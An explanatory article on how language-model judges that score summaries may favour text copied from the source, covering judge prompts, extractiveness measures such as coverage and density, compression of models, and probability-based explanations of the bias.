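# How summarisation scores given by language models can reward copying from the source

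## Summaries, copying and the models that score them

Automatic summarisation means using a computer to shorten a text while keeping what matters. Language models now do much of this work, and they increasingly score the results too. A developer gives one model a document and another model's summary of it, and asks for a score. Researchers call the scoring model a judge. Judges are cheap and fast, and on some tests their scores track human ratings fairly well. But factors other than quality also affect the scores, and copying may be one of them. A summary that copies its sentences from the document can score as well as one that rewords the same content, and sometimes better.

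This becomes a practical problem when someone compresses a model, making it smaller or cheaper to run, and needs to know how much quality was lost. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) removed half of the components known as experts from the language model Qwen3.6, and had the original and the cut-down version summarise the same biomedical and news texts. Three small commercial models judged each pair of summaries. They picked the cut-down model's summary as agreeing better in meaning with the source 56% of the time for the biomedical texts and 65% for the news, where 50% would mean no difference.

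The summaries scored higher after half the experts were removed, and they may have been better. But the news test used only 50 documents, and the removal may simply have done no harm that matters for this task. The smaller model may also have relied more on the source's own sentences, as *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found for older models, and the judges may have rewarded this. The published scores cannot separate these explanations, because the methods of Yamaguchi and colleagues include no measure of copying. Their check against human readers doesn't settle the question either. With half the experts removed, judges and people agreed on the pairwise questions no more often than chance, though that figure rests on nine cases and the people did not agree much with one another.

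### Copied and reworded summaries

An extractive summary consists of words, phrases or sentences taken unchanged from the source, which is the document that the summary condenses. An abstractive summary states the source's content in new wording, and often merges several points or generalises over them. An invented example makes the difference concrete. The source has 62 words:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool for six months. Inspectors had found that the roof leaked and two of its steel beams had rusted. The council expects the repairs to cost £400,000. Season-ticket holders can use the pool at Harwick College for free until Mill Lane reopens.

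A copied summary:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane swimming pool for six months. The council expects the repairs to cost £400,000.

A reworded summary:

> Swimmers will lose the Mill Lane pool for half a year. Councillors approved the closure on Tuesday and put the repair bill at £400,000.

Both summaries are 24 words long. They report the vote, the closure and the cost, and leave out the damage and the arrangement with the college, so either would serve a reader who wants the news about equally well. To produce the copied summary, a system has to pick two sentences out of four. To produce the reworded one, it has to pick the same content and also rephrase it without changing the meaning, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. Rewording also lets a writer combine details. The leak and the rust in the roof could be summarised as "structural damage", whereas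 a copier would have to take most of a 19-word sentence or drop one of the two faults.

Real summaries mostly fall between these extremes. In *Newsroom* (2018), a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries, the mix of copying and rewording varies by publication. BuzzFeed's summaries seldom contain long copied passages. Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail, a standard test dataset, copy more than those from any other dataset or publisher in that comparison, on both of its measures (coverage and density). This matters when interpreting results about summaries, a great many of which come from CNN/Daily Mail.

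People also reword more than models do. *Not too long do read* (2025), a comparison of very short summaries of scientific papers, found that human writers used a larger share of new word sequences than every language model tested. Stronger models have not obviously closed the gap. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the models kept closer to the order of the source and condensed it less. Models therefore already stay closer to the source than people do before they are compressed. Any shift towards copying after compression is a matter of degree, and a reader who glances at a few outputs could easily miss it.

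### How a judge scores a summary

A judge's prompt normally contains an instruction, a definition of one or more criteria, the source, the summary or summaries, and a format for the answer. The judge then scores one summary on a scale or chooses between two.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, set out an influential version of the single-summary method. Their prompt tells the judge that it will receive one summary of a news article, defines a criterion such as coherence, and sets a scale from 1 to 5. The judge first writes its own list of evaluation steps (read the article, compare the summary with it, assign a score), and that list then becomes part of the prompt. One nuisance is that models tend to return whole numbers, and often the same whole number for nearly everything. The remedy is to take the probability *p* that the judge assigns to each possible score *s* and compute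 an average:

score = Σ p(s) × s

If the judge puts 70% of its probability on a 4 and 30% on a 5, the summary gets 4.3. Other prompts explain what each number means. In *TrueBrief* (2026), a summary that misses most of the key points gets a completeness score of 1. That prompt also shows the judge a "golden summary" by a human expert, so the score can depend on how close the summary is to the expert's version as well as to the source.

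Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) use the two-summary method in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They give the judge an article and two summaries, labelled A and B. The judge must choose one and rate the strength of its preference from 1 to 3, though one variant of the prompt also allows the answer "Equal". Yamaguchi and colleagues allow no ties and ask four questions about each pair: which summary contains more unsupported content, which omits more crucial information, which repeats itself more, and which is closer in meaning to the source. The result is a preference rate like the 65% above. This rate is purely relative, so two poor summaries can produce the same rate as two excellent ones.

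Another weakness of forced choices is that the judge must choose one summary even when the two are about equally good, so something other than quality can decide the result. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, but only 57% once they held the summaries to a common length. Even then, reversing the order of the two summaries changed the judge's choice on 24% of pairs for the most consistent combination of judge and prompt layout, and on 53% for the least consistent. They did not test copying, but if length and position can decide a close comparison, wording might too.

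Language-model judges largely replaced older automatic measures that compare a summary with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. *ROUGE* (2004) counts the words and word sequences that the two share. *BERTScore* (2019) compares numerical representations of their words in context, so different words with similar meanings can match. Neither measure uses the source, so copying from it raises the score only to the extent that the reference resembles the source.

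On a standard set of human ratings, the *G-Eval* scores that Liu and colleagues obtained with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the human scores, compared with 0.17 for one common form of ROUGE and 0.23 for BERTScore. This explains why language model judges are popular, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement with human raters. Some of that disagreement may arise in the last step, when the judge produces a number. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on the internal activity of two families of judge models as those models scored summaries. The predictors usually agreed with expert ratings better than the judges' scores did, so the models contained information about quality that their scores did not fully reflect.

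### What the criteria measure

Most prompts draw on the same few criteria, though papers name them differently. Faithfulness, sometimes called consistency, is how far the source supports everything in the summary. Completeness, or informativeness, is how much of the important content the summary keeps. Relevance overlaps with completeness but also requires leaving out unimportant content. Coherence is how well the sentences connect into an organised whole, and conciseness is how well the summary avoids unnecessary detail.

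*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) computes three of these from counts, which makes it easier to see what affects them. A judge checks each sentence of the summary for factual errors, and faithfulness is the share of sentences without one. The other two scores need a list of key facts, each a short statement of one piece of information from the source. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary conveys. Conciseness is the share of summary sentences that convey at least one key fact.

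Suppose the key facts of the swimming-pool story are the vote on Tuesday, the six-month closure, the damage to the roof, the cost, and the free access to the college pool. The copied summary has a faithfulness of 100%, a completeness of 60% (three facts out of five) and a conciseness of 100%. The reworded summary has the same scores, because none of the definitions depends on whose words the summary uses.

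A judge can fail to apply them that way. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, where they built a set of human ratings with help from language models. One model generated an argument that a summary sentence was faithful, another generated an argument that it was not, and a third reviewed both before a person decided. The third model's tasks included rejecting objections that treated a correct paraphrase as an error. A judge that gave the copied pool summary a 5 for faithfulness and the reworded one a 4 would be making the same mistake under its own prompt's terms.

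Copying can, however, make a summary less coherent, because a copied sentence may refer to something the summary leaves out. For example, the copied summary refers to "the repairs" but never mentions any damage. The reworded summary has a milder version of the same problem. A judge could therefore be right to mark copied text down for coherence while wrongly marking it up on another criterion, and a single overall score would hide both effects.

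### Ways of compressing a model

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, and each compression method reduces the space they take up in a different way.

Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, usually by setting them to zero. Under 2:4 sparsity, two weights in every consecutive block of four must be zero. This removes half the weights in a regular pattern that graphics processors can use to run faster.

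A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its work among many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router selects a few of them for each piece of text. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) describes expert pruning, which deletes some experts entirely and leaves the router to choose among the rest. Pruning saves memory because every expert in the model has to stay loaded, even though only a few are active at any moment.

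Quantisation deletes nothing. It stores each weight less precisely, for instance in 4 bits where the original used 16.

### Why copying is not a fault in itself

Keeping the source's words in a summary can prevent errors. In a contract, a paraphrase that replaces "may terminate" with "will terminate" changes what the parties agreed to. Errors in medicine can be worse. In one that Yamaguchi and colleagues collected, a pruned model's summary gave a concentration in milligrams per millilitre where the source had nanograms, a million-fold difference. Two of their three judges passed the summary as faithful. Copying the figure with its unit would have avoided the error.

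Broader tests also link copying to more faithful summaries. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards word pairs that occur in the source. Human readers found the resulting summaries more faithful, with no significant change in how informative or readable they were. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports that extractive summaries had the highest average faithfulness of the types it compared, as measured by an automatic checker. The apparent bias towards copied text may therefore be partly a correct response to fewer errors, and anyone who needs dependable extracts can reasonably trust a high faithfulness score.

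The score can mislead when someone reads it as evidence of a different ability. Suppose the original model writes the reworded pool summary, its compressed version writes the copied one, and the judge gives them equal marks. The marks are fair to the two summaries, but they are not evidence that the compressed model could have restated the story or merged its points, because this source happened to contain two sentences that summarised it on their own. A long inspection report may never state its main finding in one place, and five articles on the same event may each hold a different part of it. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw a difference of this kind between their two biomedical tasks. Reliability often held up under heavy pruning when the model summarised a single trial report, but began to fall at lighter pruning when it had to combine several papers. They suggest that combining sources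 depends on particular experts, while summarising a single report needs only broad matching that many experts share.

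## Measuring how much of a summary is copied

A developer who suspects that a compressed model has started to copy can check by measuring the overlap between its summaries and their source documents, without a judge or human raters. The usual procedure is to split both texts into words, find the stretches they share, turn those stretches into one or two numbers, and compare these with the numbers for other summaries of the same kind of document. The steps are simple, but small choices in them can change the results quite a lot.

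### Finding the copied fragments

Tokenisation splits a text into units called tokens, which here are words. Putting the text in lower case first makes "The" and "the" match. It also helps to decide beforehand whether punctuation marks count as tokens.

The standard way to find the shared stretches comes from *Newsroom*. A program starts at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the source. If it finds one, it records the run as a copied fragment and continues from the word after it. If the word does not occur in the source, the program marks it as new and moves to the next word. The search is greedy, so it takes the longest match at each point and never goes back to try a different split.

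The first sentence of the reworded pool summary is "Swimmers will lose the Mill Lane pool for half a year." The first three words are new. "The Mill Lane" matches the source, but the next word in the source is "swimming", so that fragment stops at three words. "Pool for" is a fragment of two words, and the last three words are new.

An implementation written from scratch is worth testing on single words. The text of *Newsroom* treats a lone shared word as a fragment, but its pseudocode, followed literally, skips lone words. If a summary shares only isolated words with its source, the literal version gives an overlap of zero.

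### Coverage and density

*Newsroom* defines two measures on these fragments. If |f| is the number of words in a fragment and |S| the number of words in the summary, then

coverage = Σ |f| / |S|

density = Σ |f|² / |S|

where both sums run over all the copied fragments. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. (It has nothing to do with how much of the source's content the summary covers, which is an unfortunate accident of naming.) Density is the average length of the fragment that each word of the summary belongs to, with new words counting as zero.

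Suppose a 20-word summary contains copied fragments of 12, 4 and 1 words. Its coverage is (12 + 4 + 1) / 20 = 0.85, and its density is (12² + 4² + 1²) / 20 = 8.05. A second 20-word summary also shares 17 words with its source, but as 17 separate one-word fragments. Its coverage is still 0.85, but its density is 17 × 1² / 20 = 0.85. Most readers would call only the first summary copied, and density distinguishes the two.

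*SinBrief* (2026) describes a summariser for Sinhala legal documents whose output has a density of about 3, compared with about 8 for systems that extract whole sentences. The coverage scores are much closer, at about 0.96 against 1.00, so the summariser looks almost purely extractive when judged on coverage alone.

Density squares the length of each copied fragment, so one long fragment can account for most of the score. In the worked example, the 12-word fragment contributes 144 of the 161 in the numerator. A few summaries that each copy a whole paragraph can therefore raise the average density of a test set, so the median is also worth checking.

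### Other ways to count

The share of novel n-grams is the percentage of the summary's n-word sequences that do not occur in the source. For single words, it is one minus coverage (a coverage of 0.85 means that 15% of the words are novel), so reporting both adds nothing. Sequences of two or three words are more informative because they also capture new combinations of words from the source. However, they do not show how the copying is distributed, and changing a single word in the middle of a copied sentence produces three novel three-word sequences.

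The longest copied run is the length of the longest stretch of words that the summary shares with the source. It reveals a single copied sentence in an otherwise original summary, which an average might hide, but it doesn't distinguish a summary with one such sentence from a summary with five. It needs a separate search because the greedy procedure can include the first word of a long run at the end of an earlier fragment, which makes the longest fragment on its list too short.

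ROUGE normally compares a summary with a reference summary, but it can equally compare a summary with its source. Precision is then the share of the summary's words, or word sequences, that also appear in the source. For single words, this is nearly the same as coverage, except that ROUGE lets each occurrence of a word in the source match only once, so a summary that keeps repeating a copied sentence loses precision. Recall is the share of the source that reappears in the summary, and it mostly reflects the summary's length.

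All of these give a number for the whole summary. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, instead sort its sentences by how the writer could have built them from the source. Each sentence gets the first label that fits:

- Sentence extraction: the sentence is identical to one in the source.
- Span extraction: it is a continuous part of one source sentence, such as "The roof leaked".
- Word extraction: it is what remains of one source sentence after deleting words, such as "The town council voted to close the swimming pool".
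- Perfect fusion: it joins pieces of two or more source sentences in their original order, such as "The roof leaked and the council expects the repairs to cost £400,000".

These labels can show differences in copying that the percentages don't. Among the older models that Durmus and colleagues tested on CNN/Daily Mail, FastRL and BertSum had similar shares of novel three-word sequences, 21% and 23%. But 40% of FastRL's sentences were continuous spans, compared with 14% of BertSum's, which more often deleted words from inside a sentence. The labels don't measure whether the resulting sentence is true. One model in the *FEQA* paper used only words from the source, but it combined the news of the death of the world's oldest person with her date of birth and so reported that she died in 1898.

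Applied to the two summaries of the pool closure, with punctuation left out and word sequences counted within sentences, the measures give:

| Measure | Copied summary | Reworded summary |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Density | 13.3 | 0.92 |
| Longest copied run | 16 words | 3 words |
| Novel two-word sequences | 0% | 82% |
| Novel three-word sequences | 0% | 95% |
| ROUGE precision on single words, against the source | 1.00 | 0.50 |
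| *FEQA* category | both sentences extracted whole | no category fits |

Counting full stops as tokens would raise the copied summary's density from 13.3 to 14.2, a small change but enough to make figures from two different programs hard to compare.

### Where the numbers mislead

The reworded summary's coverage of 0.50 looks high for a text that borrows almost no phrasing. Of its twelve shared words, seven are grammatical words such as "the" and "on", four belong to a name, a day or a sum of money ("Mill", "Lane", "Tuesday" and "£400,000"), and the other is "pool". A summary should repeat names and figures exactly, so documents full of them will push coverage up for every summariser, however well it paraphrases. This affects density less, since such matches are usually short. Leaving names, numbers and grammatical words out of the count also helps.

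Light editing causes the opposite error. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example about a supreme court ruling. The 15-word output repeats its source except that "decision" replaces "verdict" and "that" replaces "which". Measured against that one source sentence, an exact copy would have a density of 15. The two substitutions break the copied text into fragments of 5, 5 and 3 words, which lowers the density to 3.9. The *FEQA* categories do even worse, because "decision" is not in the source sentence, so no category fits and the output counts as rephrased.

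Dreyer and colleagues address this by adding the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words found in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the court example it contains 13 of the 15 words, so the copying is detectable again. Their measure, MINT, combines the subsequence with the shares of copied one- to four-word sequences, and runs from 0% for pure copying towards 100% for entirely new wording. The subsequence is a poor measure on its own because a long article has enough common words, in enough different orders, to match a good part of almost any text. On XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, one model copied only 9% of its four-word sequences, yet the common subsequence contained 55% of the words in its summaries.

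Length distorts several of the measures. A summary that consists of one continuous copied passage has a density equal to its word count, so a 60-word copy scores three times as high as a 20-word copy, though both are entirely copied. ROUGE F1, which combines precision and recall, can be higher for a partly copied summary than for a fully copied one if the partly copied summary is longer. For a 400-word article, a 20-word summary copied straight from it has an F1 of 0.10 on single words, while a 60-word summary with only 40 matching words has 0.17 because the extra matches raise its recall.

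Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, computed F1 against the source for seven summarisers, and their results show the problem with using F1 to measure copying. TextRank, an algorithm that picks two sentences from the article, scored 0.347 with summaries averaging 52 words. The language model Falcon-40B scored 0.365 with summaries averaging 66 words. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest score and wrote the shortest summaries, and Gilhuly and Shahzad acknowledge that length alone might explain its score. Precision would have been a better measure of copying.

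The length of the source also affects these measures. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) reports that coverage rises as more articles about an event are added to the source, since a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. Shortening the source has the reverse effect. When Dreyer and colleagues cut the articles in one dataset from 800 words to 500, the MINT score of the human-written summaries rose from 72.8% to 78.2%, even though the summaries were unchanged. Anyone comparing two models should therefore measure both against the same text, which should be the text the models actually received.

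Coverage and density don't detect repetition. A summary that gives the same copied sentence twice scores the same on both as a summary that gives it once, because the search can match the same part of the source again. If a model gets stuck repeating a phrase that isn't in the source, its summary will look highly original. This is a real risk with unstable models. In *Not too long do read*, the summaries from Qwen3 had a mean length of 153 words and a standard deviation of about 1,800, so some of them must have run to thousands of words. The human summaries averaged 25 words. It is sensible to check for loops before computing anything else.

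Exact matching also treats different forms of a word as different words. In the pool summary, "swimmers", "closure", "councillors" and "repair" all count as novel, though the source has "swimming", "close", "council" and "repairs". English has few endings, so the effect is limited. Finnish nouns have more than a dozen grammatical cases, and a sentence copied almost intact can lose most of its matches if the new context requires different endings. Reducing words to their dictionary forms before matching helps, as long as the evaluator does this for every system's output.

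### When low copying is a bad sign

A summariser can also avoid copying by making things up, and it will get a better score for that on every measure above. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate this with three summaries of a news story about a giant panda cub that made its public debut on a five-minute live stream. The summaries score 46%, 67% and 80% on MINT. The first two are correct. The third, which copies least, says that the cub was born on the day of its debut and that the birth lasted five minutes.

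Older models often reworded the source without staying faithful to it. Durmus and colleagues examined three models trained on XSum and found that 91% to 95% of the three-word sequences in their summaries did not appear in the source article, close to the 96% for human summaries. But when annotators checked a sample of the models' sentences that made sense, they judged only 39% to 61% of them faithful, depending on the model.

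The pattern seems weaker in later models. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured rewording as the average share of one-, three- and five-word sequences that don't appear in the source. They compared this with human judgements of faithfulness across nine kinds of text, including news, medical papers and meetings, and found no statistical relationship between the two for the commercial models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Low copying by a model of that quality therefore neither indicates nor rules out fabrication, which can only be detected by checking the summary against the source.

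*BLooP* partly checks whether new wording is useful by comparing the model's novel sequences with those in a human reference summary. Precision is the share of the model's novel sequences that the reference also uses, and recall is the share of the reference's novel sequences that the model produces. Steering the Llama model towards the source's word pairs lowered recall but slightly raised precision, so the model wrote less that was new, and a slightly larger share of it matched the human wording. A reference shows only one way of putting things, so "half a year" would count as a miss if the reference said "until spring".

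Accurate new wording does not prove good abstraction. A model could replace words in each source sentence with synonyms and get a very low density without merging any points or leaving out any details. The measures only describe wording, so someone has to read a sample of the summaries to check whether they merge and generalise the content.

### Choosing a baseline

None of these scores has a fixed threshold for too much copying, because the normal level depends on the documents. Bannihatti Kumar and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Are Abstractive Summarization Models truly ‘Abstractive’?*, measured the share of a summary's distinct words that occur in the source. On CNN/Daily Mail, the share was 75% for human summaries and 94% for BART, a small summarisation model. On XSum, it was 52% for human summaries and 61% for a version of BART trained on that dataset. A share of 75% would match the human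 summaries on CNN/Daily Mail but exceed both the human and BART figures on XSum.

The natural baseline for a compressed model is the original model, given the same documents, prompt and length limit. It is also useful to measure human summaries of those documents and the first three sentences of each document, to show how large a given shift is. Both models should write summaries of similar length, because density in particular is hard to interpret otherwise.

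Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, asked nine language models from 2023 and 2024 for three-sentence summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. Coverage ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 and density from 2.3 to 3.3, compared with 0.81 and 2.1 for summaries by people. (The rows for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are identical on every measure, which is probably a misprint.) The models were about level with people on coverage, but their higher density shows that they copied somewhat longer stretches. The two Llama models copied most.

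*Not too long do read* has figures for newer models with downloadable weights, in this case for one- or two-sentence summaries of biomedical abstracts:

| Writer | Mean length in words | Novel words | Novel two-word sequences | Novel three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 25 | 46% | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 35% | 77% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 33% | 74% | 88% |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 39% | 81% | 93% |
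| Llama 4 | 43 | 40% | 82% | 93% |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 38% | 81% | 93% |

Most of the models wrote far more than the researchers did, which makes the comparison less clear. Gemma 3 came closest to the researchers' length but still reused more of the source's wording than they did. Neither set of measurements includes the strongest models of late 2026, so anyone evaluating one of those, or a compressed version of one, will have to measure copying themselves.

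The difference in copying between small and large models can be much larger than any of the differences above. Wang and colleagues also trained versions of BART to imitate the summaries of their nine large models. The large models had an average coverage of 0.83 and a density of 2.7, while the BART models averaged 0.95 and 9.3. Part of the increase probably comes from BART's earlier training on CNN/Daily Mail's copy-heavy summaries, and this kind of training is a different process from pruning or quantisation. Still, an evaluator would want to know about a density more than three times as high before trusting a judge's score.

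## Why a judge can score copied text higher

A judge may score copied text higher simply because it has fewer errors. The score is misleading when it rises for a reason that isn't in the prompt, such as the source's wording being familiar to the judge. A copied summary gets a high score in both cases, so to tell them apart, a developer has to look at how the extra marks could arise.

### The credit that copying deserves

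In *UniSumEval*, Lee and colleagues found that summaries with more new wording tended to be less faithful when weaker models wrote them. The correlation between new wording and faithfulness was −0.24 for the small models BART and Flan-T5, and −0.14 for four models with downloadable weights (Phi-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral). They found no link for three commercial models, where the correlation was 0.05.

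Even a correlation of −0.24 is weak. It means that about 6% of the variation in faithfulness (the square of −0.24) is associated with the amount of rewording, and for −0.14 the share is 2%. There was also little variation to explain in the commercial models' summaries, since people judged 96% to 97% of their sentences correct, compared with 80% to 84% for the two small models. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

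A judge therefore has little reason to trust a strong model's copied sentences more than its reworded ones, but it may have reason to do so for a weak model. Heavily compressing a strong model could make its rewording less reliable, and copying would then be safer.

The judge's mistakes may also favour copied text. Lee and colleagues had Claude 2.1 check every summary sentence for errors, then showed its verdict and reasoning to human annotators. The annotators overruled Claude in 19% of their decisions on sentences it had flagged, but in under 3% on sentences it had passed. A judge should rarely wrongly flag a sentence copied whole, because it can find that sentence in the source. If the wrongly flagged sentences are mainly reworded ones, a copied summary will score higher than an equally faithful rewording.

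The published figures don't show where the false alarms fell. False alarms made up 22% of the flags on the commercial models' summaries and 18% on the small models'. The commercial models reworded more, which could explain the difference, but they also made fewer real errors, which alone would raise the share of flags that are false.

### When copied sentences mislead

A summary can consist entirely of sentences from the source and still be wrong. Suppose a longer report on local swimming pools contained this passage:

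> Harwick College reopened its pool in March. The pool at Mill Lane is closed. It needs repairs costing £400,000.

A summary made of the first and last sentences would lead readers to think that the college's pool needs the repairs. Its coverage is 1.00, and a judge that looks up each sentence separately will find both in the source. Copying part of a sentence can be similarly misleading. If the source has "Opponents claim that the closure is illegal", a summary that copies only the last four words presents an accusation as fact.

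In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) labelled the errors of extractive summarisation systems. Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) used these labels for part of FIB, the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark, which they introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*. FIB contains 457 pairs in which the unfaithful summary came from one of 15 extractive systems working on CNN/Daily Mail articles. The starting set had 100 articles, so if every system summarised every article, about 30% of the summaries were unfaithful. A language model that copies most of a sentence may well have a lower error rate, because it can still replace "it" with the right name, which a purely extractive system cannot do.

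### Criteria that exclude background knowledge

FIB counts a summary as faithful only if a reader could infer everything in it from the document alone. One of its articles is about a woman who fell from Peveril Point. A summary that called Peveril Point a cliff would be unfaithful if the article didn't say so, even though it is a cliff.

Human writers often add this kind of information. Tam and colleagues had to edit about 30% of the human reference summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and 90% of those from XSum before using them as faithful examples, usually because the summaries contained true information that was missing from the article. XSum is an extreme case because each reference summary is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset removes from the source. Any fact that appeared only in that sentence then has no support in the remaining text.

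A summary copied from the source cannot fail in this way. That advantage is fair when the user wants nothing from outside the document, as with a contract. It is less fair when the summary is supposed to explain a difficult text to newcomers, because the same rule then penalises the writer for adding explanations that the source lacks.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* indicates the size of the penalty. Liu and colleagues scored summaries with four fact-checking methods that split each summary into claims and look for evidence for each one. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with news stories for general readers, the human summaries averaged 0.689 and those from the five language models averaged 0.741 when the methods used only the source as evidence. When the methods also used the web, the human scores rose to about the level seen on the other four datasets. On those datasets, the human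 summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the models' summaries even without the web. The difference fits the instructions, since the SciNews prompt invited explanations of technical terms and the other four prompts forbade outside information.

Liu and colleagues also used the five models as ordinary judges, outside the fact-checking pipelines, and left out each model's verdicts on its own summaries. The judges ranked the human summary above the model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons and gave it higher marks for faithfulness on average, even though the human summaries followed the source's order less closely. This is evidence against a strong general preference for text that stays close to its source, at least in judges from early 2026. It doesn't rule out a mild preference for copied wording, because Liu and colleagues did not measure copying and the human summaries may have been good enough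 to rank higher anyway.

### Copied words are easy to predict

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. When the source is in its context, the model can predict a copied passage very well, because after the first word or two the source shows what comes next. A reworded passage is harder to predict, even when it is just as accurate.

Researchers have used these probabilities directly as scores. The simplest is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the summary's tokens, given the source. Tam and colleagues point out two faults in it. Every extra token lowers the total, which favours short summaries, and a summary in common wording can score well even if it has little to do with the source. They adjust for length by averaging over tokens, and for common wording by subtracting the score the summary would get without the source.

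The result is length-normalised pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a summary *s* and a document *d*, PMI compares the probability of the summary given the document with its probability alone:

PMI = log [P(s | d) / P(s)]

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens *T* gives the average:

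score = (1/T) Σ [log P(token | source, earlier tokens) − log P(token | earlier tokens)]

Each term in the equation above measures how much the source raises the probability of one token. The equation printed in the paper has the logarithms outside the sums, but the version above follows the paper's text, which describes an average over tokens.

A summary could report the damage at Mill Lane as "steel beams had rusted", which comes from the source, or as "the metal had corroded". This example uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms, and counts each word as one token.

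| Word | Probability with the source | Probability without it | Difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| steel | 0.4 | 0.001 | 5.99 |
| beams | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 |
| had | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| rusted | 0.9 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| Mean for the copied phrase | | | 3.87 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| metal | 0.05 | 0.002 | 3.22 |
| had | 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| corroded | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.61 |
| Mean for the reworded phrase | | | 1.83 |

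The copied phrase scores about twice as high, though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. On average log-likelihood alone, they score −0.34 and −1.85, a gap of 1.52. Subtracting the no-source term to get PMI widens the gap to 2.04. "Steel beams" is improbable without the source, so adding the source raises its probability more. The same should be true of names, figures and technical terms.

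The formula does not measure whether a summary is true. In the misleading summary about Harwick College, the only unlikely word is the "It" that begins the second sentence. Everything after it is copied word for word from the source and gets the high scores that copied text usually gets.

Tam and colleagues applied the formula to 23 language models with between 1 billion and 176 billion parameters. For each article, they scored a faithful summary and an unfaithful one, and counted the model as correct if the faithful summary scored higher. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. BLOOM, the largest model, was correct 72.4% of the time when the unfaithful summaries came from models that write new sentences, but only 9.6% of the time on the 457 CNN/Daily Mail pairs, where the unfaithful summary was copied from the article. In those pairs, BLOOM usually scored the copied summary higher.

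Further comparisons point to copying as the cause. When the copied summary was faithful, the models still preferred it to the human one. When they compared a human summary containing an error with its corrected version, neither of which was a straight copy, they preferred the corrected version about 80% of the time. So their probabilities reflected errors, but copying affected them much more.

FIB is now mainly of historical interest. Its models date from 2022 or earlier, and the 9.6% may partly result from scoring with PMI. Plain log-likelihood did better on the copied pairs, and Tam and colleagues suspect that PMI favours copied text more, as it does in the example above. The human summaries in CNN/Daily Mail are also bullet-point highlights, so the copies may have scored higher partly because they read like ordinary prose. Most importantly, Tam and colleagues measured how probable each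 summary was, rather than asking a model which one was accurate.

### From predictability to a verdict

A prompted judge's score does not depend directly on the probability of the summary's words. Even *G-Eval* uses only the probabilities of the possible scores. Predictable text has an advantage with such a judge only if its predictability affects the score the judge generates.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found signs of this in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They had GPT-4 rate summaries from SummEval, a dataset of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Experts had already rated these summaries on four criteria. They then used a version of GPT-3 to compute each summary's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability per token. A value of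 5 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

The table gives the average perplexity of the summaries that received a low mark (2) and the top mark (5):

| Criterion | GPT-4, marked 2 | GPT-4, marked 5 | Experts, marked 2 | Experts, marked 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
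| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

The experts also gave higher marks to more predictable summaries, so part of the pattern probably reflects quality. But GPT-4's marks followed perplexity more closely than the experts' did, and Stureborg and colleagues call this excess a familiarity bias. The bias is largest for coherence, where perplexity was 2.81 lower for summaries with top marks than for those with low marks when GPT-4 did the scoring, but only 0.44 lower when the experts did. For consistency (faithfulness), the differences were 1.55 and 0.99. If this bias helps copied text, the effect is more likely to appear in coherence and relevance scores than in faithfulness scores.

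The bias would favour copying only on the assumption that a judge responds to how predictable the summary is given everything in its prompt, including the source. Stureborg and colleagues computed perplexity from the summary alone. In the invented example, that gives the copied phrase a perplexity of 67 and the reworded one 40, so the copied phrase is less familiar by their measure. When the source is included, the copied phrase drops to 1.4 and the reworded one to 6.4, so the copied phrase becomes the more predictable one.

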